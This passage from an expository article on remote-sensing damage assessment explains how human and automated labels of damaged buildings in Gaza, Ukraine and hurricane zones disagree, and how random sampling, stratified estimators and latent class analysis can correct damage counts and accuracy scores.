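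The two sets of labels agreed on 51 to 75 per cent of buildings, depending on the settlement. In three of the settlements, the satellite analysts recognised 65 to 76 per cent of the buildings that the researchers had labelled completely destroyed, but only 6 to 17 per cent of those labelled highly damaged. The highest agreement, 75 per cent, was in Accumoli, but it is misleading because the analysts there marked 152 of 153 buildings as unaffected and missed 38 of the 39 that looked damaged in the aerial photographs.

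Haste and a poor scale were part of the problem. In a sixth settlement, Pescara del Tronto, the service's labels agreed with labels from drone images on 60 per cent of buildings. When the researchers read the same satellite image again, without a deadline and with a simpler scale, agreement rose to 81 per cent. They had designed the scale themselves, which probably helped. Even so, they recognised only 46 per cent of the buildings that were damaged but not destroyed. UNOSAT's analysts had more time than those who mapped the Italian settlements, but also a far larger area to cover. Their July 2025 map of Gaza came out four weeks after the image was taken.

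### Points without outlines

UNOSAT publishes each damaged building as a point but does not release the building outlines it works with, which makes its labels hard to audit. To find out how often the analysts miss damage, an auditor would need a list of the buildings they judged undamaged. If a house has no point, an analyst may have found it intact, or it may have been missing from the outlines.

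By 5 September 2024, Scher and Van Den Hoek's program had marked 175,691 buildings as damaged, while UNOSAT's survey, completed a day later, had marked 163,778. The researchers couldn't tell whether the difference of about 12,000 came from the way UNOSAT draws its outlines or from real disagreement about damage.

Labelling each building also requires matching the UN points to building outlines from another source. *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones*, the study of Mariupol, widened each OpenStreetMap outline by 7.5 metres and gave the building any UN point that fell inside. A point inside several widened outlines went to the building with the nearest centre, and a building with several points kept the most severe class. These rules are reasonable, but they can label a long block as destroyed when only one wing is ruined, and they can assign a point to the intact house next door.

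### The same buildings from a drone and a satellite

*Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger comparison than the Italian one. It compares labels made from drone images with labels made from satellite images for 15,814 buildings photographed after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey in the United States, 14,268 of them after Ian. The drone images have a resolution of 2 to 5 centimetres and the satellite images 30 to 80. Both sets of labels use the same building outlines and the same scale: no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed, and "un-classified" for an outline with no building in it. The satellite images were taken between five days before the drone flights and two days after. The researchers left out one site where the flooding had changed between the drone and satellite images.

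The drone labels came from an existing dataset. For the satellite labels, 83 annotators labelled 33,434 views, about two per building. Reviewers rejected or edited 41 per cent of the image tiles, and a committee then went through every building and changed 24 per cent of the labels. No one saw the drone images while labelling. The committee was looking at the same satellite images as the annotators, so its corrections suggest how much people can differ in reading the same image.

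The drone and satellite labels differed for 29.02 per cent of the buildings. This is the most favourable figure, because it counts a building as a match if any satellite view of it agreed with the drone label. With the satellite image closest in time to the drone flight, which is nearer to what a relief agency would have, the figure is 32 per cent. With the least favourable choice of views, it is 36 per cent.

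Overall, the satellite labels showed less damage than the drone labels, by at least 20.43 per cent according to the paper's headline figure. That figure appears to reflect the larger number of buildings labelled undamaged from satellite images, and the gap varies greatly between classes. Among buildings with "minor damage" on the drone labels, the satellite annotators labelled 132 undamaged for every 100 they also labelled minor. Among those with "major damage", they labelled 238 either minor or undamaged for every 100 they also labelled major. The counts of destroyed buildings differed by only 3 to 5 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

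Manzini and colleagues also compared satellite views of the same building, and found different labels in 7.4 per cent of 16,261 pairs. They conclude that variation among satellite images cannot explain the gap between satellite and drone labels. The 7.4 per cent is probably too low, because the committee looked at all the views of a building together and could make their labels consistent. The direction of the differences is better evidence for the conclusion, because most of the buildings were undamaged and random errors would have moved more labels up the scale than down.

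Manzini and colleagues do not treat the drone labels as the truth, even though the drone images are more than ten times sharper, because they had no inspectors' records to check either set of labels against. Drone labels can miss damage, since floodwater can ruin a house without leaving any sign visible from overhead. They can also overstate it. After Hurricane Laura in Louisiana, people misread drone images, and repairable houses were demolished as a result, according to a 2024 study by the US National Academies that Manzini and colleagues cite. The two sets of labels have such different totals that at least one must be wrong, and possibly both.

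The close match for destroyed buildings should also hold for bombing, because a collapsed building is easy to recognise after a hurricane or an air strike. Destroyed buildings make up a large part of the labels in Gaza, where UNOSAT had counted 123,464 destroyed structures by October 2025, about half of all structures there. The figures for lighter damage apply less well to bombing. The hurricane scale counts missing roof tiles and standing water as minor damage, and neither is typical of shelled concrete blocks. The hurricane annotators also had only images from after the storm, whereas UNOSAT's analysts can compare before and after. But blast and shellfire often damage walls and interiors that cannot be seen from above, so UNOSAT's three observed classes probably also understate lighter damage, though 29 per cent is not an estimate of their error rate.

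### Agreement between people

Amnesty International's Decode Darfur project offers some evidence on how well people agree about images of a conflict zone. Launched in late 2016, it asked volunteers to look for signs of human settlement in satellite images of Darfur, in western Sudan, because most of the region's villages were on no map. Cornebise, Worrall and colleagues (2018) report in *Witnessing atrocities* that 28,600 volunteers gave 13 million answers about 2.6 million tiles, each about 100 metres square, in just over three weeks. An expert also labelled 4,187 of the tiles, and the volunteers' majority vote matched the expert's labels well.

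The researchers also tested how many volunteers each tile needed. Most tiles had four or five answers, so they simulated groups of different sizes by redrawing those answers at random 10,000 times. Precision improved with group size but soon levelled off, while recall hardly changed. Extra volunteers can outvote someone who mistakes a bush for a hut, but they do not help if nearly everyone overlooks the same kind of hut. The researchers thought a more thorough tutorial might help with that problem.

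Spotting a settlement is easier than judging whether it has been destroyed. The project relied on three experts to label about 11,000 tiles for destruction, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. Amnesty International's *Using artificial intelligence to scale up human rights research* (2020) recommends giving each image to several volunteers and comparing every labeller with the others and with experts. UNOSAT's method sheet for Gaza also gives no agreement rate for its analysts.

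### What a program learns from the labels

Random mistakes in the labels do limited harm to a program that learns from many examples, because they have no pattern to learn. The network that Cornebise and colleagues trained on the volunteers' answers found signs of habitation that the volunteers had missed in some tiles. Consistent mistakes do more harm. If labellers never mark a building with an intact roof as damaged, the network learns that an intact roof means no damage.

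Scoring against these labels favours programs that miss the same damage. Suppose 100 buildings in a district are damaged, 30 of them only in their walls, and labellers working from overhead images mark the other 70. An optical program trained on such labels marks exactly those 70, so its precision and recall against the labels are both 100 per cent, although it has missed 30 damaged buildings. A radar program finds 85 damaged buildings, 65 with damaged roofs and 20 with damage only to their walls. Its recall against the labels is 93 per cent, but its precision is only 76 per cent because the 20 buildings with damaged walls count as false alarms. The radar program gets the lower score although it found more of the damage, and a developer who adjusts it to score better may make it worse at finding damaged walls.

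Testing a program on buildings it has not seen does not check whether the human labels are right. *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* labelled 2,405 buildings in Mariupol from the UN points. Civil engineering experts labelled the remaining 3,905 from the images and were told to follow the UN classification as closely as possible. The study then trained its networks on three quarters of the city and tested them on the fourth, using each quarter once as the test area. This keeps a network from memorising the test buildings, but the labels in every quarter follow the same conventions. The networks' best balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for each class) was 86 per cent, which measures how well they reproduced the UN's way of reading photographs.

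The whole field has this problem. Manzini and colleagues identified 11 public datasets for training programs to assess disaster damage from the air, and all of them used labels made only from images. Labelling from sharper images would not simply solve the problem. A program trained on satellite images with labels made from drone images would tend to report more damage than the satellite images can support, because many of its training images would show apparently sound roofs labelled "damaged".

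### Why researchers use UN labels anyway

Labels that people make from satellite images are often the best evidence available in a war zone. When REACH (2022) planned a study of damaged homes in Ukraine, it judged drone surveys "rather impossible" for security reasons and chose to work with UNOSAT on high-resolution satellite images. UNOSAT's labels also rely on different evidence from radar maps. Rain and growing crops disturb the radar signal but rarely make a person mistake an intact house for a collapsed one in a photograph. Agreement between the two is therefore some evidence that both are right, at least for destroyed buildings away from the edges of damaged areas. Near those edges, the 15-metre rule and large radar pixels can produce the same mistake.

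UNOSAT has also surveyed the whole of Gaza repeatedly since October 2023, and no other public source of labels made from sharp photographs has done the same. Labels that miss much of the lighter damage can still show where destruction is concentrated and how it spreads, provided they miss a similar share everywhere. UN-Habitat recommends using its satellite assessments in Yemen to compare cities and neighbourhoods rather than as totals.

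Researchers can avoid some of the weaknesses by leaving out the least certain classes, as Dietrich and colleagues did when they trained their program. They can also use the confidence levels to narrow the selection further. The data table for Sudan in UNOSAT's *ArcGIS REST Services Directory* also has a column for checks on the ground, with separate codes for points that proved correct, points that proved wrong, and points not yet checked.

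## How can checking a small sample correct a damage count?

A program can flag buildings as damaged across a whole city in hours, but nobody has time to check every flag by eye. People can carefully check a few hundred buildings, and if they choose those buildings at random, they can use the results to correct the total for the city. Researchers who map forests and farmland have a standard procedure for this. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013; published in *Remote Sensing of Environment* in 2014) divides it into three parts: drawing the sample, deciding the reference label for each sampled place, and analysing the result. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) updates the guidance for the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites,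 which coordinates the work of space agencies. Both documents deal with land cover, but the method works the same way for buildings.

### Drawing the sample

The protocol calls for a probability sample, in which every building in the area has some chance of selection and the researcher knows that chance for each building selected. In practice, a computer draws at random from a list of building footprints. A building missing from the list cannot be selected, so the corrected total covers only listed buildings.

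A simple random sample would often include very few flagged buildings. Olofsson and colleagues therefore recommend stratified sampling, which means dividing the list into groups, such as flagged and unflagged buildings, and drawing at random within each. The researcher can check a larger share of a small group without distorting the estimated total, because the analysis weights each group by its true size.

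If checkers drop a building because it stands next to another one in the sample, or replace it with a neighbour that is clearer in the image, they no longer know each building's chance of selection, which they need to correct the count. They should also leave out the buildings used to train the program, since a program is usually more accurate on its training examples. And they should check the same unit that the map marks. If a map marks single buildings, checking only whether each city block contains some damage will make the map look more accurate than it is.

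### Labelling a building without visiting it

In peacetime, a surveyor can go to the sampled address. Olofsson and colleagues allow for places that are too dangerous to visit, but they require the reference labels to be better than the map's. Labelers can achieve this by using better evidence or by reading the same evidence more carefully.

Sharp satellite photographs are better evidence than a radar map. A map that UNOSAT's analysts drew from such photographs is harder to improve on, because checkers would need drone images, photographs from the street, or more time and more readers for each building.

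The readers should work blind, without knowing what the map shows for a building. A reader who knows that a program flagged a house may see damage in an ambiguous shadow. Mixing flagged and unflagged buildings in random order helps, because readers would soon guess that a long run of buildings had all been flagged. Tyukavina and colleagues give their highest rating for independence to checks in which the readers work blind and belong to a different organisation from the mapmakers.

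Using several readers also helps. Olofsson and colleagues give a worked example in which three analysts inspect each sampled place, and cite a study that required five interpreters to agree on a label. Readers can record their confidence and a second choice of label, to show how much the total depends on the doubtful cases. Readers who agree can still all miss damage that no image shows, and even small errors in the reference labels can badly distort the corrected total.

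Photographs and videos from the ground can settle some of the doubtful cases. The checkers should look for them equally hard at every sampled address. If they search only around flagged buildings, they will find hidden damage there and overlook it elsewhere.

The map and the photographs used to check it also have to show damage up to the same date. If the map shows damage up to 8 July and the checkers use a photograph from 11 October, a house destroyed in August will count as one that the map missed. Olofsson and colleagues warn that mismatched periods are a major source of error, and in a city under daily bombardment a gap of a few weeks could be enough to distort the estimate.

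### Correcting the total

Consider a city of 200,000 buildings where a program flags 80,000. Checkers examine a random sample of 400 flagged and 600 unflagged buildings.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings in the city | 80,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 |
| Buildings checked | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Found damaged | 300 (75%) | 60 (10%) | 360 |
| Estimated damaged in the city | 60,000 | 12,000 | 72,000 |

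About 20,000 of the program's 80,000 flags are false alarms, and the program missed about 12,000 damaged buildings. Counting flags therefore overstates the damage by about 8,000 buildings. The count would be right only if false alarms and misses were equal in number, and there is no reason to expect that. Mapping a larger area does not reduce the problem, because the program makes the same errors over more buildings.

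The corrected figure of 72,000 comes from what statisticians call the stratified estimator:

estimated total = N₁p₁ + N₂p₂

The estimated number of damaged buildings is N₁p₁ + N₂p₂, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged buildings in the city, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares that checkers found damaged in a sample of each group. Here that gives 80,000 × 0.75 + 120,000 × 0.10 = 72,000.

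A different random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another:

standard error = √[ N₁² p₁(1 − p₁)/(n₁ − 1) + N₂² p₂(1 − p₂)/(n₂ − 1) ]

The new terms, n₁ and n₂, are the numbers of buildings checked in each group. The standard error is about 1,730 buildings for the flagged group and about 1,470 for the unflagged group. Because the samples are separate, the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2,270. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95 per cent confidence interval, so the estimate is 72,000 damaged buildings, plus or minus about 4,500.

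The same sample also measures the program's accuracy. Its precision is 75 per cent, plus or minus 4 percentage points. Its recall is 83 per cent (60,000 of 72,000), plus or minus 3 points. Dividing 300 by the 360 damaged buildings in the sample gives the same recall, but only because the checkers sampled both groups at the same rate, 1 in 200. If the rates had differed, they would have had to scale the results up to the whole city first.

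The margin of 4,500 covers only chance in choosing the sample, not sampled buildings that the checkers couldn't label because of cloud or a missing image. If 30 of the 540 unflagged buildings counted as undamaged were in fact unreadable, and all 30 were damaged, the damaged share of the unflagged group would be 15 per cent instead of 10. The total would then be 78,000, a change larger than the sampling margin. Olofsson and colleagues ask researchers to report how many sampled places they could not label, and there are likely to be many in a war zone.

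### When damage is rare

In a second city of the same size but with much less damage, the program flags 5,000 buildings. Checkers confirm damage in 320 of 400 flagged buildings, or 80 per cent, and find it in 6 of 600 unflagged ones, or 1 per cent. The corrected total is 4,000 + 1,950 = 5,950, plus or minus about 1,600. That margin is 26 per cent of the estimate, compared with 6 per cent in the first city, even though the program seems more accurate here.

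Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. It has 195,000 buildings, so each of the 600 that the checkers examined represents 325 buildings. If the sample had included seven damaged buildings instead of six, the estimated total would have been 325 higher. Recall is even less certain, at 67 per cent plus or minus 18 points.

Olofsson and colleagues' example has the same problem. In their invented forest map of 10 million pixels, a program marked 200,000 as deforested. Analysts checked 640 pixels and corrected the figure to 235,086, plus or minus about 68,000. About 59,000 of the corrected total comes from just 3 deforested pixels, found among the 490 sampled from land the map showed as unchanged.

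Finding no missed damage in the sample would not prove that there was none in the city. The standard error formula would give zero for the unflagged group, which is wrong. Tyukavina and colleagues calculate that when a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent. In this city, 2.3 per cent of the unflagged buildings is about 4,500, almost as many as the program flagged.

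How the checkers divide their effort therefore depends on what they want to know. The table compares three ways of splitting 1,000 checks in the second city.

| Flagged / unflagged buildings checked | Margin on the total | Margin on precision |
|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 (equal) | ±1,700 | ±4 points |
| 93 / 907 (best for the total) | ±1,300 | ±8 points |
| 25 / 975 (in proportion to group size) | ±1,500 | ±16 points |

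Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the total for a given number of checks. It assigns checks to each group in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of buildings in the group and p is the share that are damaged. Large groups get more checks, and so do groups with a mix of damaged and sound buildings. The researcher has to guess p or estimate it from a small pilot sample. Olofsson and colleagues suggest a simpler rule: check 50 to 100 places in each rare group and divide the rest among the common groups by size. A poor split widens the margin of error but does not bias the total.

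Checkers can reduce the margin of error further if they know where the program is likely to miss damage. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend sampling a separate buffer group around the mapped change, because missed change tends to lie at its edges. Suppose that 15,000 of the unflagged buildings in the second city stand close to flagged ones and 10 per cent of them are damaged, compared with 0.25 per cent of the other 180,000. The city still has 5,950 damaged buildings in total, but the best split of 1,000 checks over three groups cuts the margin from about 1,300 to under 1,000. In Gaza, UNOSAT's "possibly damaged" class would make a natural buffer group, since UNOSAT analysts use it for structures near craters and damaged buildings.

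Damage is rare enough in Ukraine that even low error rates can produce many mistakes relative to the count. Dietrich and colleagues ran their program over the whole country and estimated that over 400,000 buildings, about 2.7 per cent of those larger than 50 square metres, had likely sustained damage in the first two years of the war. If only 1 per cent of the 14.6 million unflagged buildings were damaged, the program would have missed 146,000. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of undamaged buildings, about the same number of flags would be false.

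A small sample can be enough to correct the count, because the margin of error depends on how many buildings the checkers examine and hardly at all on what share of the country's buildings they cover. If 70 per cent of the flags were right and 1 per cent of the unflagged buildings were damaged, about 1,450 checks would give a margin of error of about 20 per cent. Roughly 1,290 of those checks would be on unflagged buildings, most of them presumably far from the front.

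Obtaining sharp images of 1,450 scattered places is the expensive part. Researchers can save money with cluster sampling, which means choosing blocks of land and checking many buildings in each. But neighbouring buildings tend to be in similar condition, so each extra check in a block adds less information. Olofsson and colleagues cite a European land-cover study in which a block of 10 by 10 kilometres gave no more information than 25 randomly chosen points.

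### Why videos cannot replace the random sample

Investigators have located thousands of videos and photographs from recent wars to exact addresses. This footage often shows damage more clearly than any satellite image, but it is not a representative sample. People film where they have phones, a connection and a reason to film, so they are more likely to record a falling tower than a cracked wall in an emptied village. Investigators can also place a clip more easily if it includes a minaret or a shop sign.

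The effect can be large. Suppose that 32,000 of the 72,000 damaged buildings in the first city collapsed, and that the program found 95 per cent of these and 74 per cent of the other 40,000, which have lighter damage. Overall recall is 83 per cent, as before. If nine in ten located videos show a collapsed building, recall measured on the videos will be about 93 per cent. A researcher who used that figure to correct for missed damage would estimate about 64,600 damaged buildings, which is about 7,400 too few.

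Collecting more videos wouldn't help, because this footage isn't a random sample, and adding to it would bring the estimate closer to 93 per cent rather than to the true figure. To reweight the videos, the researcher would need to know each building's chance of being filmed and posted. That chance is unknown, and it may be zero on a street whose residents have all fled. Footage is also nearly useless for measuring false alarms, because few people post videos of intact houses.

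Tyukavina and colleagues make the same point about reference data collected along roads, or only where sharp images exist. They say researchers should use such data in a statistical model instead. They consider it less satisfactory to limit the claim to the places that had a chance of being selected.

Sharp satellite images of wars can have this bias too, because companies often take them to order. Edler, Glasze and colleagues (2025), in *Remote sensing analysis for documenting human rights violations*, reviewed 51 studies published between 2006 and 2023. They point out that customers typically order images after a particularly bad event has become known, so the archive illustrates a war without documenting it systematically. Whole wars can also be left out. Ukraine had the most studies in the review, while Mali, Burkina Faso and Yemen had none, despite high death tolls.

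Footage is still good evidence about the building it shows. A verified video of a ruined house in a district where a program flagged no damage proves that the program missed some damage there, but it cannot show how much.

### Corrected totals in practice

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many damage maps of war zones follow this protocol. The closest thing to an audit is a review by Edler and colleagues, although it covers only studies that mention human rights and ends before most of the Gaza maps were made. They found that until 2013 researchers mostly used satellite images to check reports from people on the ground. From 2014 researchers more often started from the images and checked the results against other remote data. In some of the studies, researchers wrote that validation was impossible, and in others they reported none. In 2024, Ballinger wrote that major news organisations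 had published radar-based damage estimates for Gaza although no study had tested such methods building by building on a large scale.

His own benchmark of 12 cities helped to fill that gap, but the cities were not chosen at random from places at war, so its scores do not give a margin of error for a total elsewhere. Scher and Van Den Hoek's figure of 175,691 damaged buildings in Gaza, like the Ukrainian total, is a count of buildings flagged as damaged. UNOSAT surveys the whole of Gaza, so a sample matters less there for comparing a program with UNOSAT, but a small, carefully labelled one could still be used to correct UNOSAT's own count. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a map with no accuracy assessment as "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis", and they advise mapmakers to set aside at least 30 per cent of their budget for the assessment.

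*HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool that partner organisations use after earthquakes, storms and fires. An analyst labels some buildings in a satellite image, and the tool trains a small model on them and applies it to the rest. The analyst can then draw a separate validation sample and label it by eye. The tool reports precision, recall and an estimated total of damaged buildings with a 95 per cent interval. The interval includes a finite-population correction, which narrows it when the sample is a large share of all the buildings. The correction narrows the interval by about 23 per cent when the analyst checks 400 of a village's 1,000 buildings, but has almost no effect when the analyst checks 400 of 80,000.

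HASTE's interval is reliable only if the sampling and labelling behind it are sound. The analyst has to draw the validation buildings at random and cannot reuse the ones that trained the model, which people tend to pick because they are clear examples. The labels also come from satellite images, so the interval cannot account for damage that is invisible from above. Within those limits, the arithmetic could be applied to war damage.

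Statisticians have also developed a more general method, prediction-powered inference, which Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, applied to satellite maps. For a simple total, it starts with the program's answer for every building and adds the average correction from a random sample:

corrected share = share flagged in the city + average of (checker's label − program's label)

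The labels are 1 for damaged and 0 for undamaged. The program flags 40 per cent of buildings in the first city. Among the 1,000 checked buildings, it flags 400 and the checkers find 360 damaged, so the average correction is −0.04. Adding this to the program's 0.40 gives a corrected share of 36 per cent, or 72,000 buildings, the same as before.

The margins differ, though. If the 1,000 buildings are a simple random sample, the checkers' labels alone give a margin of about 6,000. Adding the program's flags in this basic way reduces it to about 4,900, and the stratified estimator reduces it to 4,500. The basic method gives every flag full weight, while the stratified one uses the sample to set the weight, as do more refined versions of prediction-powered inference. The map is useful even though its own total is wrong. With the stratified estimator, 1,000 checks give an estimate about as precise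 as 1,780 checks would without a map. Lu and colleagues found gains of up to 17-fold in examples about forests and house prices.

They mainly study relationships between variables, which a biased map can also distort. They used 67,968 map points and 500 reference points to estimate how forest cover in the United States changes with elevation. The estimate from the map alone understated the relationship, and its confidence interval missed the true value. Combining the map and reference points gave an unbiased estimate with a much narrower interval than the reference points alone.

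Dietrich and colleagues looked at whether some types of building in Ukraine were more prone to damage than others and found no country-wide pattern. If their program misses more damage in warehouses than in houses, the map could hide a real difference in damage between the two, and researchers would need to check a random sample of buildings to find it. Lu and colleagues recommend that mapmakers publish such a sample with every map so that other researchers can make their own corrections. If the mapmakers don't, users can draw a sample themselves and label it from images.

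## What does an accuracy score mean when the labels are themselves wrong?

A random sample can correct a damage count only if the checkers label the sampled buildings correctly. In the invented city where damage was rare, checkers found damage in 6 of 600 unflagged buildings, which implied that the program had missed about 1,950 damaged buildings. But checkers who mistake one sound building in a hundred for a damaged one would also report damage in about six, even if the program had missed nothing. Wrong labels can also make accuracy scores too high or too low.

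### One map, many scores

Suppose a map classifies 85 per cent of buildings correctly and the reference data are right for 86 per cent. If there are only two possible labels, the map and the reference data agree on a building when both are right or both are wrong.

Suppose a map classifies 100 buildings as damaged or undamaged and gets 15 wrong, while the reference labels used to score it get 14 wrong. The map's true accuracy is 85 per cent, but its score depends on how many errors the two share. If they share none, they disagree on 29 buildings and the map scores 71 per cent. If the errors are independent, meaning that the map is no more likely to be wrong where the reference is wrong, both are wrong about roughly 2 buildings and the score is about 75 per cent. If the map repeats all 14 of the reference's errors, they disagree on one building and the score is 99 per cent.

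In *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, Foody (2024) simulated a map that was 85 per cent correct, like this one, at every level of prevalence, with reference data that were 86 or 95 per cent correct. When the errors were correlated, meaning that the map and the reference data tended to be wrong about the same places, all four of his accuracy measures came out too high. When the errors were independent, the measures were usually too low, though precision and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, could be slightly too high when the class was rare. Foody expects correlated errors when the map and the labels come from similar evidence, such as two satellite images that differ only in sharpness.

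The table shows how this happens by applying a worked example from Foody (2023), *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, to 1,000 buildings, of which 100 are damaged. The program has a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. The imperfect reference correctly labels 90 per cent of the damaged buildings and 90 per cent of the sound ones, so it labels 180 buildings as damaged.

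| | Perfect reference | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, labelled damaged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Flagged, labelled undamaged | 180 | 170 | 90 |
| Not flagged, labelled damaged | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| Not flagged, labelled undamaged | 720 | 650 | 730 |
| Agreement | 80% | 74% | 90% |
| Apparent recall | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| Apparent precision | 31% | 35% | 65% |

If the errors are correlated, the program also flags all 90 undamaged buildings that the labellers wrongly marked as damaged, and those flags count as correct. A reader would conclude that about two in three flags are right, when fewer than one in three is.

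Even very good reference data can produce a misleading accuracy score. In another of Foody's 2024 simulations, based on maps of lakes and rivers, the reference caught about 96 per cent of the water and mislabelled almost no land. When the map's errors were correlated with the reference's, a true recall of 85 per cent appeared as nearly 89 per cent, because water that both missed was left out of the recall calculation.

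The 86 per cent balanced accuracy reported for the networks trained in Mariupol is probably too high, because the networks probably share errors with the UN-style labels used to test them. It is harder to tell whether a radar program's score against UNOSAT's labels is too high or too low. Damaged walls that radar detects and analysts miss lower the score, while UNOSAT's 15-metre rule and the large radar pixels raise it because both mark the same intact neighbouring buildings as damaged.

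Correlated errors can also make a worse map score higher than a better one, as in the example where an optical program outscored a radar program that had found more of the damage. Tyukavina and colleagues describe simulations by Radoux and Bogaert, who made maps that were 80 to 93 per cent accurate and a set of reference datasets, each sharing half of its errors with one of the maps. With every dataset, the map that shared its errors scored highest.

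Checking more buildings does not make up for wrong labels, because a larger sample only narrows the margin of error around the wrong value. In a calculation that Tyukavina and colleagues cite, 100 places with labels 99 per cent correct gave a better estimate of a map's accuracy than 10,000 places with labels 95 per cent correct.

### Why rare damage looks common

Wrong labels distort the amount of damage as well as the scores. In Foody's 2024 simulation, a class that really covered 1 per cent of the area appeared to cover 14.7 per cent when the reference was 86 per cent correct. In a town of 10,000 buildings, 1 per cent is 100 damaged buildings, and the labellers correctly mark 86 of them. They also wrongly mark 14 per cent of the 9,900 sound buildings, which is 1,386. Together that makes 1,472, or 14.7 per cent:

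labelled share = (0.01 × 0.86) + (0.99 × 0.14) = 0.1472

Of the 1,472 buildings labelled "damaged", only 86 are damaged, so about 94 per cent of those labels are wrong. The map's apparent recall is the share of these 1,472 buildings that it flags as damaged. If the map's errors are independent of the label errors, it flags 85 per cent of the 86 damaged buildings and 15 per cent of the 1,386 sound ones. Its apparent recall is then 19 per cent, although its true recall is 85 per cent. As damage gets rarer, apparent recall falls towards 15 per cent, the map's false-positive rate.

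Precision changes with how common damage is. Measured recall does too when the reference labels contain errors, though researchers often treat it as a fixed property of a program. If a program's measured recall is much lower in a lightly shelled town than in a ruined one, the program may still be working equally well in both.

### Working backwards

Someone who knows the reference's error rates can reverse the calculation:

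true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Both rates here are those of the reference. For the town above, the formula gives (0.1472 − 0.14) / (0.86 − 0.14) = 0.0072 / 0.72 = 0.01, the true 1 per cent.

When damage is rare, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the assumed error rates. A researcher who assumed that the reference was 87 per cent correct would estimate that 2.3 per cent of buildings were damaged, more than twice the true share. One who assumed 85 per cent would get −0.4 per cent, which is impossible. The correction is much steadier where damage is widespread. If 60 per cent of buildings are damaged, the same reference labels 57.2 per cent as damaged, and assuming 87 or 85 per cent accuracy gives estimates of 59.7 and 60.3 per cent. The method would therefore suit the northern Gaza Strip better than Ukraine as a whole.

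Applying the formula separately to flagged and unflagged buildings can correct the program's scores in the same way. In the independent-errors column of the table, the labellers marked 90 of 260 flagged buildings as damaged, or 34.6 per cent. The formula corrects this to 30.8 per cent, or 80 buildings. For the 740 unflagged buildings it gives 2.7 per cent, or 20 buildings. The program therefore found 80 of the 100 damaged buildings, so its true recall is 80 per cent.

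This step requires independence, meaning that the labellers make mistakes at the same rate among flagged and unflagged buildings. In the correlated column, the formula gives 180 damaged buildings among the flagged ones and −80 among the others. The total of 100 is still right, since it depends only on the reference's overall error rates, but the split is impossible. The negative count makes the error obvious here, but weaker correlation can give wrong answers that look plausible.

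The labels' error rates are hard to measure in a closed war zone. Tyukavina and colleagues describe methods that use a small set of nearly perfect labels, perhaps a few hundred, to measure the errors in a larger, less accurate set. Nobody can produce such accurate labels for a city that inspectors cannot enter. Error rates taken from elsewhere, such as the hurricane comparison by Manzini and colleagues, are a weak substitute.

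### Estimating errors from patterns of agreement

Doctors have a similar problem when no test for a disease is perfect. Many use latent class analysis, a statistical method that estimates the error rates of several sources from how often they agree, without treating any source as correct. "Latent" refers to the true condition, which nobody observes.

Suppose that three sources cover every building in a town: analysts' labels from satellite photographs, a radar program, and residents' reports. Each either marks a building as damaged or does not, so there are eight possible patterns of answers. The standard model, which *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) sets out for three tests, assumes that the sources make independent errors once the building's true condition is fixed. The probability of a pattern is then

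P(pattern) = π × (a₁ × a₂ × a₃) + (1 − π) × (b₁ × b₂ × b₃)

Here π is the prevalence of damage. Each a is the chance that a source would give the answer it did if the building were damaged, which is its recall if it answered "damaged" and one minus its recall otherwise. Each b is the chance of the same answer if the building were undamaged, which is the source's false-positive rate if it answered "damaged" and one minus that rate otherwise.

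In an invented town of 10,000 buildings, 4,000 are damaged. Analysts have a recall of 70 per cent, radar 80 per cent and residents 50 per cent, and each source has a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. The probability that analysts and radar mark a building and residents do not is

(0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.1174

which is 1,174 buildings. The radar column of this table gives the numbers for all eight patterns. The last column replaces the radar program with one that reads the analysts' own photographs.

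| Analysts | Radar or photo program | Residents | Buildings, with radar | Buildings, with photo program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,126 | 1,226 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1,174 | 1,274 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 334 | 234 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 534 | 234 |
| Yes | No | No | 766 | 666 |
| No | Yes | No | 966 | 666 |
| No | No | Yes | 606 | 906 |
| No | No | No | 4,494 | 4,794 |

A researcher sees only these counts. To recover the error rates, software usually searches for the values that make the counts most probable, but with three sources the steps can be done by hand. Analysts mark 34 per cent of buildings and radar marks 38 per cent. If the two were unrelated, both would mark 12.92 per cent. They actually both mark 23 per cent, an excess of 0.1008. Under the model, that excess equals

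π(1 − π) × D(analysts) × D(radar)

where D is a source's recall minus its false-positive rate. The excess is 0.0576 for analysts and residents, and 0.0672 for radar and residents. Multiplying the two excesses that involve analysts and dividing by the third cancels out the other sources:

0.1008 × 0.0576 / 0.0672 = 0.0864 = π(1 − π) × D(analysts)²

The number of buildings that all three sources mark supplies the last equation, which gives π = 0.4. D for the analysts is then √(0.0864 / 0.24) = 0.6. They mark 34 per cent of all buildings, so their false-positive rate is 0.34 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.10, and their recall is 0.10 + 0.6 = 0.70. Both rates are correct, and the same steps recover the rates for radar and residents.

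The equations also have a second solution, with the damaged and sound labels swapped. Researchers exclude it by assuming that every source is more likely to mark a damaged building as damaged than a sound one.

### Why it takes three sources

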